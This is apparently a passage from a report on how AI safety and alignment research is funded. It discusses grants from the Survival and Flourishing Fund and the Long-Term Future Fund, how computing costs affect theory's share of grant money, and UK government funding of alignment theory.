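The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million across 89 grants in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches for AI systems. He also wants to support safety specifications for AI, which could involve some formal work. If theory's share of the fund's grants has fallen, the money may have gone to policy, which would not add to the swing towards experiments. The fund began in 2019, so it can't provide a baseline for 2017–2019.

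The Long-Term Future Fund supported independent theorists, whom headcounts often miss. In late 2020 it gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for a mathematical theory of alignment (EA Funds, *November 2020*, 2020). The next spring it gave Alexander Turner $30,000 to formalise the problem of avoiding side effects (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). In the same round David Krueger received $200,000 for salaries and computing at a new deep learning group in Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI received $48,000 to hire research engineers. The fund thus paid for both theoretical and empirical work, but these grants are too few to show a trend.

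The fund was also small. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants, averaging about $43,000. Their total, just under $35 million, is less than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 call alone. EA Funds is now closing the fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million. The new fund will still consider individuals, but it mainly aims to help new organisations get started. Independent theorists may therefore find it harder to get money, although nothing in the announcement criticises theory. Someone could use EA Funds' public database to classify all the old fund's public grants by method and year.

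### Computing costs and government money

Theory's share of grant money can fall even if funders support the same people. Suppose a funder pays five theorists and five experimentalists $200,000 each and spends another $200,000 on computing for each experimentalist. Theory gets $1 million out of $3 million, or 33 per cent. If computing rises to $600,000 per experimentalist, theory gets $1 million out of $5 million, or 20 per cent. To compare grants with headcounts, we would have to separate salaries from computing, but public descriptions of grants are short and rarely include enough detail to do so.

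Governments also pay for theory, and a database of philanthropic grants leaves that money out. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a funding programme called the Alignment Project, which includes learning theory among its research areas. The questions in that area, how to predict the way training data changes a model and which training methods favour helpful behaviour over deception, overlap with the theoretical topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The institute also funds the research on asymptotic guarantees described earlier. If a theorist moved from a foundation's grant to one of the institute's, the database would show a loss for theory even though the same person was still working on it.
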